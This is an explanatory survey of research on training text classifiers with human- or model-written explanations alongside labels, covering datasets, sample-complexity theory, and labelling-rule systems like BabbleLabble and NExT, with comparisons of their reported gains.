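# Learning from natural-language explanations in text classification, and when it beats training on labels alone

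## What an explanation adds to a labelled example

Text classification is the task of giving a piece of writing one label from a fixed list. A spam filter sorts email into wanted and unwanted, a shop sorts reviews into favourable and unfavourable, and someone building a database sorts sentences by the relation they state between two people or firms. The programs that do this, called classifiers, mostly learn from thousands of texts that people have labelled by hand. A training algorithm adjusts the classifier until its answers match the human labels. For most of a decade, researchers have also collected explanations, which are sentences written by a person or a language model saying why a label is right. They hope that a classifier learns more from the label and explanation together than from the label alone.

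e-SNLI is a large collection of sentence pairs, each made up of a premise and a hypothesis. A classifier labels each pair as entailment (the hypothesis follows from the premise), contradiction (the premise rules it out) or neutral (neither holds). In one pair, the premise describes a baby who has played with her other toys and decides that the guitar looks fun too, and the hypothesis is "A blonde baby." The correct label is neutral, and the annotator explained, "Not all babies are blonde."

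Most classifiers today start from a pretrained language model, a neural network trained to predict words in a huge amount of text. Fine-tuning continues its training on examples of one task. For the baby item, the model processes both sentences and gives each of the three labels a probability. The training algorithm computes a loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to "neutral", and adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce it. The loss is 0.69 when that probability is 0.5 and 0.11 when it is 0.9. Encoders, such as the widely used RoBERTa, process the whole text and output the label scores in one pass, while decoders generate the label as the next word. The label-only baseline is a model fine-tuned this way on labels alone.

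*TLRD* (2026), a study of language models that classify rows of tables, includes fine-tuning on labels alone as a check and reports competitive results in places. But the models trained this way nearly lost the ability to explain their answers. When asked to justify its answers on one dataset, a label-only Gemma 3-12B scored lower than the same model before any fine-tuning.

Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues (2018), in *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations*, point out that a yes-or-no label holds only one bit of information; a choice among three holds at most 1.6. The label "neutral" does not indicate whether the problem is the baby, the guitar or the hair. A model can also predict the right label for the wrong reason. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, cite an earlier finding that a network given only the hypotheses, without the premises, got 67%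 of the labels right, partly because words such as "old" appear so often in neutral hypotheses. The annotator's sentence identifies hair colour as the problem and adds a fact about the world, but it is less clear whether the model needed that fact. Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, suggest that on some tasks people may be unable to tell a large model anything it does not already know or could not infer from the input.

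### Kinds of explanation

Hase and Bansal use "explanation" for whatever a person gives when asked why an item has its label, which covers quite different things. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviews 65 datasets and distinguishes highlights, which are input words marked as the reason; free-text explanations, which are newly written sentences; and structured explanations, which are written under constraints such as a fixed chain of facts. A highlight should be short and sufficient, meaning that the marked words alone support the label. Comprehensiveness is a stricter standard that requires marking all the evidence. If a review calls a film horrendous and then says it isn't worth more words, "horrendous" is a sufficient highlight, but a comprehensive one also includes the second remark.

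For the baby item, the natural highlight is the word "blonde". Hartmann and Sonntag (2022) observe in *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations* that a highlight can convey only the importance of parts of the input. The fact that babies have various hair colours is not in either of the two sentences, so only free text can supply it.

Other explanations read almost like program code. TACRED, a collection of news and web sentences, includes one about somebody's husband dying in 1995, with placeholders for the two names. Its label is Person-Spouse, and the explanation is that the phrase "'s husband" occurs between the names and that no more than five words separate them. Wiegreffe and Marasović classify such explanations as free text because people wrote them in ordinary English, but they can be used differently. A short program can check the husband rule against a million other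 sentences, whereas checking "Not all babies are blonde" against another pair requires a program that already understands a good deal of language. However, the husband rule is narrow and misses "is married to", which means much the same.

All of these explain a single example, but an explanation can also cover a whole task. *CLUES* (2022), a benchmark of classification problems over tables, pairs each problem with sentences on "how to solve the task", such as how to tell poisonous mushrooms from edible ones. It tests whether a model can then handle a new problem with no labelled examples. A similar explanation for e-SNLI might be that the answer is "neutral" when the hypothesis adds a detail that the premise leaves open, which applies to a great many pairs. The explanation "Not all babies are blonde" helps with another pair only if blonde babies come up again or the model infers the general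 rule from it.

### Three datasets that recur

Much of the evidence comes from e-SNLI, SemEval and TACRED, which differ greatly in how many explanations they contain. The sizes below are those Hase and Bansal used.

| Dataset | Explained training items | All training items | Test items | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 549,367 | 549,367 | 9,824 | 3 |
| SemEval | 203 | 7,016 | 2,715 | 19 |
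| TACRED | 169 | 68,124 | 15,509 | 42 |

The sentence pairs in e-SNLI come from an older dataset, SNLI. According to *Lost in Inference* (2024), crowd workers received an image caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis to fit each label. One worker, for example, wrote "A blonde baby" to fit the neutral label. Camburu and colleagues then had other workers highlight the decisive words and write an explanation that reused at least half of them. The researchers collected one explanation for every training pair and three for every test pair. Workers under time pressure used templates ("Just because X doesn't mean Y"), and the researchers sent about 11% of the explanations back for rewriting. Of 1,000 explanations that the researchers graded by hand, 9.6% were wrong, as were nearly 20% of those for entailment pairs. The explanations also leak the label, since a classifier that read only the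 explanation predicted the correct label 96.83% of the time.

SemEval here means a 2010 competition on classifying relations between nouns. Hendrickx, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *SemEval-2010 Task 8*, describe 10,717 sentences, each with two marked nouns and labelled with one of nine relations or "Other". In "The cup contained tea from dried ginseng", for example, tea and ginseng have an Entity-Origin relation. Direction counts, so cause-then-effect and effect-then-cause are separate labels, which makes eighteen plus Other (*Classifying Relations by Ranking with Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2015). Some relations are less clear than others even to people, and two annotators agreed on 96% of the candidate sentences for Content-Container but only 58% for Entity-Origin.

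TACRED holds 106,264 sentences labelled with one of 41 relations or "no relation". Stoica, Platanios and Poczos (2021), in *Re-TACRED*, had the whole dataset re-annotated and found that 23.9% of the original labels were incorrect. Existing models scored 14.3 points higher on average with the corrected labels, so a half-point lead on the original TACRED is very small compared with the effect of the label errors.

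Wang, Qin and colleagues (2019) collected the explanations for both SemEval and TACRED in *Learning from Explanations with Neural Execution Tree*, giving crowd workers a list of permitted building blocks ("between", "no more than", "occurs") and some examples. These explanations cover about one SemEval training sentence in 35 and one TACRED sentence in 400. A null result on full TACRED therefore concerns only 169 rule-like sentences spread over 68,124 items, and it would be a stretch to extend it to explanations in general.

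### Target, input and prior

Hase and Bansal sort the ways of using explanations by where the explanation enters the mathematics of training. Write $X$ for the inputs, $Y$ for the labels and $\theta$ for the model's weights. Training looks for the most probable weights given the data:

$$\hat\theta=\arg\max_\theta\, p(\theta\mid X,Y),\qquad p(\theta\mid X,Y)\propto p(Y\mid X,\theta)\,p(\theta)$$

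An explanation can serve as the target $Y$ that the model must predict, the input $X$ that it reads, or the prior $p(\theta)$, which favours some weights over others before training on any labelled examples.

An explanation can serve as a target, an input or a prior. When it is a target, the model learns to output "neutral, because not all babies are blonde" instead of just "neutral". When it is an input, the model receives the premise, the hypothesis and "Not all babies are blonde", and returns a label. When it is a prior, it shapes which weights training favours. For example, a program can turn the husband rule into a labeller, run it over unlabelled sentences and add the results to the training data. A penalty on models that ignore the word "blonde" would also count as a prior. Using an explanation as a prior requires interpreting it, which means converting its words into a constraint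 on the model, and even a good explanation is useless if it is converted badly.

The three differ in what they demand once the classifier is at work on new texts. Explanations used as targets or priors have done their job by the end of training, and nobody has to write another. Explanations used as inputs have to come from somewhere. Hase and Bansal add a variable $Z$ for text that does not arrive with the new item, and average over its possible values:

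$$p(\theta\mid X,Y)\propto\int p(Y\mid Z,X,\theta)\,p(Z\mid X)\,p(\theta)\,dZ$$

A person can write the explanation $Z$ for each new item, but this is reasonable only where someone is already present. A model can also generate $Z$. The classifier can instead read one fixed set of explanations alongside every item, which works for up to about a hundred explanations. Or the system can retrieve explanations that people wrote for training items, which is the approach Hase and Bansal favour.

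The borders between these uses are soft, and a small case from their paper shows why. Suppose a model predicts $y=\theta x$ plus random noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and starts with a normal prior on $\theta$ with mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$. The best estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\mu/\tau^2+\sum_i x_iy_i/\sigma^2}{1/\tau^2+\sum_i x_i^2/\sigma^2}$$

A teacher who wants the student to reach a particular $\hat\theta$ can add a copy of the first data point with an invented label $y'$, which puts $x_1y'/\sigma^2$ into the numerator, or leave the data unchanged and move the prior mean $\mu$. Either method can produce any value of $\hat\theta$ as long as $x_1$ is not zero, so the same information can be supplied as a target or as a prior. Hase and Bansal acknowledge that extending this to neural language models would take a more serious analysis.

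### Scores

Accuracy is the share of test items the classifier labels correctly. F1, for a given label, is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of items given the label that belong to that class) and recall (the share of items in that class that are given the label). Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is the share of wanted items the classifier catches when its threshold is set to flag only a stated fraction of unwanted ones, such as 1%.

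Accuracy on TACRED gives credit for every correct "no relation" prediction, whereas the customary F1 gives none. This is why Hase and Bansal's label-only RoBERTa could have an accuracy of 88% when Stoica and colleagues put the best published F1 scores of the time at about 71.5. SemEval's official score likewise leaves out Other and averages F1 over the nine real relations.

### What a fair comparison requires

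The explanation method and its baseline should use the same base model and labelled examples. This is easy to get wrong when explanations also produce labels. Wang and colleagues report two baselines on TACRED that use the same classifier. The label-only baseline, trained on sentences that people labelled in the time it took to write the explanations, scored an F1 of 30.4. The other scored 41.4, but it was trained on sentences labelled by using the explanations as exact rules.

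That second figure also accounts for annotation time. Wang and colleagues put the time for a label plus an explanation at double that for a label alone, so the fair comparison for 170 explained sentences is about 340 labelled ones. Hartmann and Sonntag cite an earlier study in which highlighting also doubled the time, and they found no measurement comparing highlights with free text. Likewise, if a large model writes the explanations instead of annotators, the baseline should at least get that model's labels.

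Giving a classifier explanations at test time is the mistake that most exaggerates their benefit. In *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?*, Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues (2025) used 840 e-SNLI pairs to train and test four encoders, attaching an explanation to each pair at both stages. Human explanations raised accuracy by about 29 points on average, and explanations from GPT-4o mini, which was told not to hint at the label, raised it by up to 19. A deployed classifier would not have a human explanation of each new text, and anyone who could write one could label the text instead. If a language model writes the explanations, the system contains two models, and the larger one should also be tested as a classifier on its own.

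Explanations may also help for reasons unrelated to their meaning. In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to rate conversations for naturalness, completeness and relevance, with and without explanations written by larger models. Explanations lowered the test loss in all 18 combinations of dataset and quality. On 500 conversations that experts had rated by hand, the squared error for naturalness fell from 0.0175 to 0.0117. When the team replaced the explanations with random dictionary words, the benefit was small. Words drawn at random from the real explanations beat labels alone, but the real explanations worked best. Shah and colleagues attribute the benefit of the words drawn from explanations to noise that keeps the model from overfitting. That may be right, but words from explanations of badly rated conversations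 still carry meaning, so the dictionary words are a cleaner control.

Finally, training involves chance in the order of the examples and the starting values of new weights. A random seed fixes these choices, and a different seed gives a slightly different model. Across five seeds, Camburu and colleagues' label-only model averaged 84.01% on SNLI with a standard deviation of 0.25, and a version that also learned to write explanations averaged 83.96% with 0.26, so a single run could have put either ahead. In Wang and colleagues' TACRED experiments, the standard deviation reached 2.4 points for some methods. The size of the test set also limits how precisely accuracy can be measured. With accuracy $p$ on $n$ items, the 95% margin is roughly $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which comes to 0.7 points on e-SNLI and 1.6 on SemEval. For the difference between two models on SemEval, Hase and Bansal give a margin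 of about 2.3 points, so a reported gain of one point there could easily be due to chance.

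## Why one explanation can be worth many labels

Suppose a spam filter uses a rule that requires some words and forbids others, from a vocabulary of 1,000 words. For example, a rule might flag any message that contains "prize" and "claim" but not "invoice". A rule can require, forbid or ignore each word, so there are $3^{1000}$ possible rules. In the worst case, a yes-or-no label rules out at most half of the remaining rules, so finding the exact rule can take at least $\log_2 3^{1000}$, or about 1,585, labels, no matter how someone chooses the messages. But if a person explains that only ten particular words matter, $3^{10}=59{,}049$ rules remain.

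Training messages usually arrive at random, and a standard calculation gives a number of labels that is enough in that case. Let $H$ be the set of rules, and assume that one of them labels every message correctly. Call a rule bad if it gets more than a share $\varepsilon$ of messages wrong. A bad rule agrees with one random label with probability below $1-\varepsilon$, and with all $m$ labels in the training set with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are at most $|H|$ bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits the whole training set is below $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. To keep that chance below $\delta$, it is enough to have

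$$m\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H|+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

The table works this out for $\varepsilon=\delta=0.05$.

| What the learner knows in advance | Natural log of the number of rules | Labels that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,098.6 | about 22,000 |
| At most ten words matter, but not which | 60.9 | about 1,280 |
| Which ten words matter | 11.0 | about 280 |

A learner that prefers short rules can reach the middle row's figure without an explanation. Most of the drop from 22,000 labels comes from knowing that the rule is short, and naming the words saves roughly another thousand. All three figures are upper bounds that assume the set contains a perfect rule, and on easy data a filter may need far fewer labels.

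### Explanations as side information

Real labels rarely follow a simple rule without exception, and exceptions increase the number of examples needed to guarantee a low error. With $m$ training examples, the bound on a rule's error shrinks in proportion to $1/m$ if some rule fits them all, but only in proportion to $1/\sqrt m$ if none does. Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, show that 320 examples with a perfect rule can give a bound of the same order as 100,000 without one.

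*A new learning paradigm* (Vapnik and Vashist, 2009) proposed narrowing this gap with privileged information, meaning data that exists for the training examples but not for new ones. In one of Vapnik and Izmailov's examples, a classifier has to recognise cancer in biopsy images during surgery, when there is no time to consult a pathologist. Training can use the reports that pathologists wrote about older images.

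The algorithm extends the support vector machine, which places a flat boundary between two classes, as far as possible from both. When no boundary separates the classes, each training example gets a slack, the amount by which it may miss its proper side. Vapnik and Izmailov suspect that having to estimate this extra number for every example causes the slower rate. Vashist and Vapnik proved that the $1/m$ rate would return if a teacher could supply the slacks of the best boundary.

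Teachers don't know the slacks, so the extended algorithm learns to predict them from the side information. If a report describes a confusing sample, the algorithm might predict a large slack, and training would then tolerate a mistake on that image. Vashist and Vapnik bounded the classifier's error by the share of examples to which the predictor gives slack, plus a term that shrinks as $1/m$. But the predictor itself usually learns from data at the slow rate, so the speed-up depends on reports that make hard cases easy to recognise.

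A year later, Pechyony and Vapnik, in *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information*, gave conditions that guarantee the fast rate. The main one is that some function of the side information exactly reproduces the losses of the best classifier, so the reports would have to reveal which images even that classifier gets wrong. Sharoni and Sabato (2023), in *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM*, found an error in the proof. The proof uses the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a set of rules can label in every possible way, which replaces $\ln|H|$ when the set is infinite. Pechyony and Vapnik had added the dimension of the classifiers to that of the functions that read the side information, but Sharoni and Sabato constructed a case where both are $d$ and the combination has dimension $3d$. They also showed that the worst-case guarantee beats ordinary training only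 if the side information's capacity is similar to or smaller than the input's. A simple flag for "ambiguous" would meet that condition, but a free-text explanation that a model converts into hundreds of numbers might not.

Experiments with side information are also discouraging. In *Unifying distillation and privileged information*, Lopez-Paz and Vapnik (2015) train a teacher model on both the input and the side information. They then train a student model, which gets only the input, to match both the teacher's probabilities and the true labels. In *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*, Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024) re-ran one of the original tests on artificial data, using each example's exact distance from the true boundary as the side information. With 200 training examples, the student reached 95% accuracy and the label-only baseline reached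 87%, but with 2,000 examples both reached 95%. On four real datasets from areas such as online shopping and healthcare, the methods they tried did not beat a model without side information. However, side information need not explain anything. It can be, for example, an online shop's record of what a customer clicked on after the model's prediction. The results are therefore stronger evidence against the training methods than against explanations.

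### Explanations that point to features

A slack measures only how far to trust an example, whereas most explanations also identify which features matter. Poulis and Dasgupta (2017), in *Learning with feature feedback*, analysed annotators who label a document and mark a few words that indicate the label, such as "filibuster" for politics. In their model, each document is a mixture of $T$ topics, some of which are predictive, meaning that each corresponds to one of $k$ labels. The document takes the label of one of its predictive topics, picked at random in proportion to the topic's share of the text.

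From labels alone, even finding a match of topics to labels that could have produced the data is NP-complete, so nobody knows a fast method that works in every case. When annotators also mark words, each of which points to one or more topics, an algorithm only has to count how often each topic comes up with each label. If there are $|P|$ predictive topics, all equally common, the number of documents needed grows as $|P|\ln(Tk)$, so adding many irrelevant topics increases it only slightly. The proof still holds if annotators make occasional mistakes, but not if they repeat the same misleading association or keep skipping a predictive topic.

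The theorem's constants are large, though. With 200 topics, 20 labels and the threshold from Poulis and Dasgupta's experiments, the proof requires about 680 marks per topic for 95% confidence, whereas the experiments used two. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing how the number of marks needed grows than for estimating an annotation budget.

They also studied linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each word. Training usually penalises large weights on all words alike, and their method divides the penalty on marked words by a factor $c$. The error bound for a text $x$ then depends on

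$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{c}\lVert x_o\rVert^2+\lVert x_R\rVert^2}$$

instead of $\lVert x\rVert$, where $x_R$ holds the marked words and $x_o$ the rest. If every text has 100 distinct words, ten of them marked, and $c=20$, the quantity under the root falls from 100 to 14.5. About a seventh as many labels then give the same guarantee, provided that the annotators marked every word that the best classifier uses.

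In some settings the theoretical gain from explanations has no limit. Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues (2018), in *Learning from discriminative feature feedback*, studied an algorithm that accompanies each prediction with an earlier example that has the predicted label. When the prediction is wrong, the teacher names a feature that the new item has and the earlier one lacks. The number of mistakes depends on the size of the true rule, not on the number of features, which can be infinite. Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025), in *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, found a problem where such feedback cuts the worst-case number of mistakes from infinity to one.

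Suppose a filter flags messages whose share of capital letters exceeds an unknown cut-off. Labels alone show only that the cut-off lies somewhere between the highest share that wasn't flagged and the lowest share that was. The next message can always fall in that range, so a learner can keep making mistakes forever. If the teacher always names the true cut-off, a single explanation reveals it, such as "its share of capitals is above 0.37 and the earlier message's is not".

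The theory is less reassuring when teachers make mistakes. *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2020) gives mistake bounds for imperfect teachers when the rule being learned divides the examples into a small number of groups. But Bar Oz and colleagues proved that for some kinds of teacher, no algorithm can guarantee that the extra mistakes become negligible over time.

### Explanations as constraints

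Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, do not need a perfect rule or perfect explanations. They turn an explanation into a requirement on the classifier's behaviour, for example that the word "delicious" must push a restaurant review towards "favourable". Let $H_\tau$ be the classifiers that violate the requirement by at most $\tau$ on average. Training checks the requirement on unlabelled texts and picks the classifier in $H_\tau$ with the fewest errors on $n$ labelled ones. Apart from a small correction for checking only some texts, its true error is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

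$$\mathrm{err}(h^*_\tau)+2R_n(H_\tau)+2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $h^*_\tau$ is the best classifier that meets the requirement, and $R_n$, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well a set of classifiers can fit random labels on $n$ examples. A stricter requirement lowers the middle term because fewer classifiers remain. If it excludes the good classifiers, it raises the first term, and more labels do not remove that error.

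For linear classifiers, the team calculated how much an explanation helps if it fixes the direction of the weights to within an angle $\tau$. With many features, the complexity shrinks by a factor of about $\sin\tau$. At ten degrees that factor is 0.17, and since complexity falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, about a thirtieth of the labels give the same complexity. The theorem assumes inputs spread evenly over a sphere, which does not describe text well. For a network with one hidden layer of $m$ units and a total output weight of at most $B$, $\tau$ measures how closely the explanation fixes the network's gradient, and the team's bound beats the standard one only if $\tau<2B/(3m)$. With 1,000 units, the explanation would have to fix the gradient to within 0.07% of $B$, which is far more precise than an ordinary sentence.

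### What the model already knows

The figure of 22,000 labels is for a learner with no preference among the rules. A pretrained model favours some rules over others, and the bound can account for this. If each rule $h$ has a probability $P(h)$ before any labels arrive, and the learner picks the most probable rule that fits the data, then $\ln(1/P(h))$ for the true rule replaces $\ln|H|$. If pretraining has already put a probability of one in a thousand on the right rule, about 200 labels suffice, so even an explanation that stated the whole rule could save only about 200. This quantifies Hase and Bansal's concern that a large model may already have the information that people's explanations would provide. Explanations help more when pretraining favours the wrong feature, or when the model could not have read about the rule, as with a company's private policy.

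The saving also depends on interpreting the explanation correctly. If one of the ten words in the spam example is wrong, the perfect rule may no longer be among the 59,049 candidates, and no number of labels will recover it. Poulis and Dasgupta point out that a marked "filibuster" could stand for that word, for words that occur with it or for a whole topic. The literal reading applies to few documents, while a broad one may include words the annotator did not mean. Free text is even harder to interpret. A program that turned "Not all babies are blonde" into "answer neutral whenever the hypothesis contains 'blonde'" would mislabel pairs whose premise already mentions a blonde baby.

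### New information and easier computation

Models can also write explanations themselves. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, studied classifiers that screen chatbot messages for harmful content, some of which write out their reasoning before the verdict. Let $X$ be the message, $Y$ its true label and $R$ the reasoning. The model generates $R$ from $X$, perhaps with some random choices, so

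$$I(Y;R\mid X)=0$$

The left side is the conditional mutual information, the average amount by which $R$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$ once $X$ is known. It is zero because processing data cannot add information about its source (the data-processing inequality). If a classifier generates the explanation "Not all babies are blonde," its weights already contained that fact.

Na notes that this argument is about information, not computation. Suppose a label depends on whether a message makes an odd or even number of requests. The message contains all the information needed, but a classifier that has to answer in one pass may still get it wrong, while one that writes a running count only has to add one at each step. Where a single pass is enough, writing out the reasoning only adds computation, and in Na's tests the reasoning seldom changed the answer.

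Training is different because the explanation can come from someone else. Let $W$ be the right rule, $S$ the labelled training examples and $E$ an explanation. If the model writes $E$ using only $S$ and what it already knows, it learns nothing new about $W$. If $E$ comes from a person or a larger model that knows more, then $I(W;E\mid S)$, the information $E$ adds about $W$ once $S$ is known, can be positive, and the explanation can exclude rules that fit the labels. Even a knowledgeable teacher adds little by restating a pattern that is obvious from the examples.

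Simulations in *CoT Information* (2025) measured this for step-by-step reasoning. One algorithm received only the correct answers, and another also received the correct intermediate steps. Each picked at random among the candidate procedures that fitted all its data. Including the steps cut the number of examples needed by a factor of 100 to 1,000, in line with a theoretical prediction of about 600. The steps came from the true procedure, so they ruled out candidates that reached the right answer through incorrect steps.

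Extra information from a teacher can also do harm if it is only the answer. In *DOPD* (2026), a study of training student models with help from larger ones, high-level hints for each step, without the worked details, raised the language model's scores by 8.3 and 10.4 points. The student did worse when given the final answer instead than when given no extra information, because it overfitted to the answers.

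## Turning explanations into labelling rules and features

The savings calculated above assume that someone has already converted the explanation into a form a program can check. One way is to turn it into a labelling function, a small program that labels any text matching its rule and abstains on the rest. A few dozen explanations can then label thousands of unread texts, and an ordinary classifier can train on the result. Hancock and colleagues built a system called BabbleLabble that does this.

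### From one sentence to thousands of labels

One of their tasks, Spouse, is to decide whether a news sentence suggests that two highlighted people are married. One sentence describes Joan Ridsdale, a payroll administrator who got a €16,000 tax bill when her husband Gordon died. Its label is "true", and the explanation is that the phrase "her husband" is within three words of person 2 (Gordon).

A semantic parser translates this explanation into code. BabbleLabble's parser uses 200 hand-written rule templates and needs no training. Some templates turn single words into symbols, so "within" becomes a distance test and "three" becomes the number 3. Others combine symbols into longer expressions until one covers the whole explanation. The parser can skip words that no template covers, and it returns every reading it can build, including incorrect ones. From 30 Spouse explanations, it produced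 156 candidate functions, only 10% of which were correct.

The correct function here returns 1 (married) if "her husband" appears within three words of the second name and 0 (abstain) otherwise. Suppose the parser also built one function that measures the distance from the first name, and another that ignores the phrase and checks only whether the sentence contains a second person. BabbleLabble can discard both without more labels. A semantic filter runs each candidate on the sentence the annotator was explaining. Since "her husband" is sixteen words away from "Joan Ridsdale", the distance function abstains on a sentence that the annotator labelled "true", so the filter removes the function. Pragmatic filters remove functions that give every sentence the same label, or that duplicate or closely match another function. They remove the check for a second person because every Spouse item contains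 two people, so the check gives them all the same label. If several readings of one explanation survive, the system keeps the one that matches the fewest sentences.

The filters left 19 functions for Spouse, 84% of them correct. The average F1 over three tasks was 46.6 with the filters and 31.2 without them. Replacing the parser's output with perfect translations written by hand raised the average only to 46.8, partly because the literal meaning of an explanation is often not the best rule. For example, one annotator wrote that "husband" occurs right before the first person. The function that followed this literally had an accuracy of 13.6%, and changing "first" to "second" raised it to 66.2%. The researchers found a better function one small change away from the correct one 57% of the time.

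### Reconciling conflicting votes

The surviving functions then run on 22,195 unlabelled sentences, and each one votes 1 for married, −1 for not married or 0 to abstain. They often disagree. A majority vote would treat a careful rule and a sloppy one alike, so BabbleLabble estimates how accurate each function is when it votes. Write $\lambda_i$ for the vote of function $i$ and $a_i$ for its accuracy. If the functions make their mistakes independently, the model that Hancock and colleagues use amounts to

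$$P(\text{married}\mid\lambda)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\sum_i w_i\lambda_i}},\qquad w_i=\ln\frac{a_i}{1-a_i}$$

Suppose two functions with 60% accuracy vote for marriage and one with 90% accuracy votes against. The odds of marriage are $1.5\times1.5/9=0.25$, a probability of 20%, although two of the three votes were in favour.

The system has to find the accuracies without knowing any correct labels, and it can do so because accurate functions agree with each other more often. Let $c_{12}$ be the rate at which functions 1 and 2 agree minus the rate at which they disagree, on sentences where both vote. With independent mistakes, $c_{12}=(2a_1-1)(2a_2-1)$, and for three functions

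$$(2a_1-1)^2=\frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}$$

If the three pairs agree 74%, 66% and 62% of the time, the values of $c$ are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The right side is 0.64, so $2a_1-1$ is 0.8 and function 1 has an accuracy of 90%, assuming it does better than chance. BabbleLabble fits all the weights at once by gradient descent, but relies on the same overlaps. Two functions that make the same mistakes would look accurate, so the filters remove closely correlated functions.

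Finally, a linear classifier (logistic regression) trains on the estimated probabilities. Its features describe the words and grammatical links around and between the two names. The classifier never receives the annotator's sentence, only labels that the sentence helped to produce, so it can learn patterns that nobody mentioned. On a task about chemicals that cause diseases, two of its strongest features were the phrases "could produce a" and "support diagnosis of", and no explanation contained any of those words. The classifier's F1 averaged 4.3 points higher than the voting model's alone.

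### The 5 to 100 times speed-up

Hancock and colleagues ran experiments on Spouse, the chemical and disease task (Disease), and Protein, which concerns whether an enzyme called a kinase affects a given protein. The baseline is the same logistic regression trained on hand-labelled sentences. The table gives F1 scores.

| Task | 30 explanations | 60 labels | 150 labels | 1,000 labels | 3,000 labels | 10,000 labels |
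|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spouse | 50.1 | 15.9 | 16.4 | 22.8 | 41.8 | 55.0 |
| Disease | 42.3 | 32.6 | 34.4 | 41.9 | 44.5 | – |
| Protein | 47.3 | 42.1 | 46.8 | 57.6 | – | – |

The claimed speed-up of 5 to 100 times compares the number of labels with the number of explanations. On Protein, 150 labels nearly match 30 explanations, and on Spouse even 3,000 labels do worse than 30 explanations. But 30 explanations took as long to collect as 60 labels, so the speed-up in annotation time is about 2.5 to 50 times.

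Some of this saving also depends on labels that the count leaves out. The team chose the settings for every method, including the baseline, on labelled development sets of 773 to 2,796 sentences. Protein's development set had 1,011 labels, and training on about that many gave an F1 of 57.6, ten points higher than the explanations gave. The Disease explanations were labelling functions from an earlier publication, translated from Python into English, so experts had already worked out good rules.

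The method also depends on having plenty of unlabelled text. Hancock and colleagues got an average F1 of 46.6 when they used the parsed explanations as labelling functions, but 37.1 when they used them as yes-or-no features of the labelled sentences, as an earlier method had done. With labelling functions, the score rose as they added unlabelled sentences, even though the number of functions stayed the same, while the features gained nothing from the extra text. A team classifying a small, closed set of documents would therefore lose most of the benefit.

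### Matching rules loosely

Annotators tend to describe the exact sentence they are labelling, so their rules are usually right but rarely apply. When Wang and colleagues applied their TACRED explanations as strict rules, precision was 83% but recall was only 14%, and on restaurant reviews recall was 4%. One annotator explained that a review was favourable because "fair" comes directly before "price". Applied strictly, that rule does not match "a fair enough price" or "reasonable price".

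Their system, NExT, gives each sentence a score between 0 and 1 for how well it fits a rule. For phrases, a neural network turns the rule's phrase and each short stretch of the sentence into lists of numbers, and compares them. In one example the network matched "chief executive of" to "executive director of". For distances, a sentence gets full marks if it meets the limit and partial marks if it narrowly misses. Conditions about left and right stay exact. NExT then combines the scores $p_1$ and $p_2$ of two conditions with

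$$p_1\wedge p_2=\max(p_1+p_2-1,\,0),\qquad p_1\vee p_2=\min(p_1+p_2,\,1)$$

For example, a SemEval explanation requires "is caused by the" between two nouns in a given order. If a sentence has the nouns in that order but uses "is produced by the" instead, the phrase match might score 0.8 and the order 1, so the whole rule scores 0.8. Two conditions that each score 0.7 give only 0.4, so a rule with several partly met conditions scores lower than any one of them.

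Sentences that match a rule exactly become ordinary training examples. Each of the others takes the label of its best-matching rule and counts for more in training when the match is closer. The classifier and the phrase matcher train together. The table compares the method's F1 scores with those of baselines that use the same kind of classifier, a recurrent network common before pretrained encoders became standard.

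| Dataset | NExT | Strict rules with voting | Labels collected in equal time | The same labels plus unlabelled text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACRED | 45.6 | 30.8 | 30.4 | 25.9 |
| SemEval | 63.5 | 43.9 | 54.1 | 52.2 |
| Restaurant reviews | 75.8 | 71.2 | 71.4 | 74.1 |
| Laptop reviews | 62.8 | 61.5 | 52.0 | 61.7 |

The last column uses Mean Teacher, which learns from unlabelled text by making the classifier agree with a running average of its earlier versions. BabbleLabble, which turns explanations into strict rules, did no better than labels alone on TACRED and ten points worse on SemEval. Loose matching accounts for much of the difference between BabbleLabble and NExT, since NExT's SemEval score fell from 63.5 to 54.6 when it could use only exact phrase matches. NExT's advantage over labels alone is large for relations but small for reviews. On laptop reviews it is 1.1 points, which is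 less than the standard deviation of either method (1.9 and 3.7).

Wang and colleagues estimate that 170 explanations on TACRED performed as well as about 2,500 labels, so each explanation was worth about 15 labels, or about seven after allowing for the doubled annotation time. *Teach me how to Label* (2021), which replaces the hand-built parser with a text-to-text model, cites another method where one explanation was worth 13 to 30 labels. These figures apply to explanations used as rules. Hase and Bansal instead retrieved explanations from the same SemEval and TACRED collections as extra input to a classifier and found no benefit.

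A stronger classifier reduces NExT's gain over training only on exact matches. With 45 explanations on restaurant reviews, NExT using BERT, an early pretrained encoder, scored 81.4, while BERT trained only on the exact matches scored 79.9. The lead was 1.5 points, compared with 4.7 for the older network. BERT trained on the whole labelled dataset reached about 85.

### Scoring a text against each explanation

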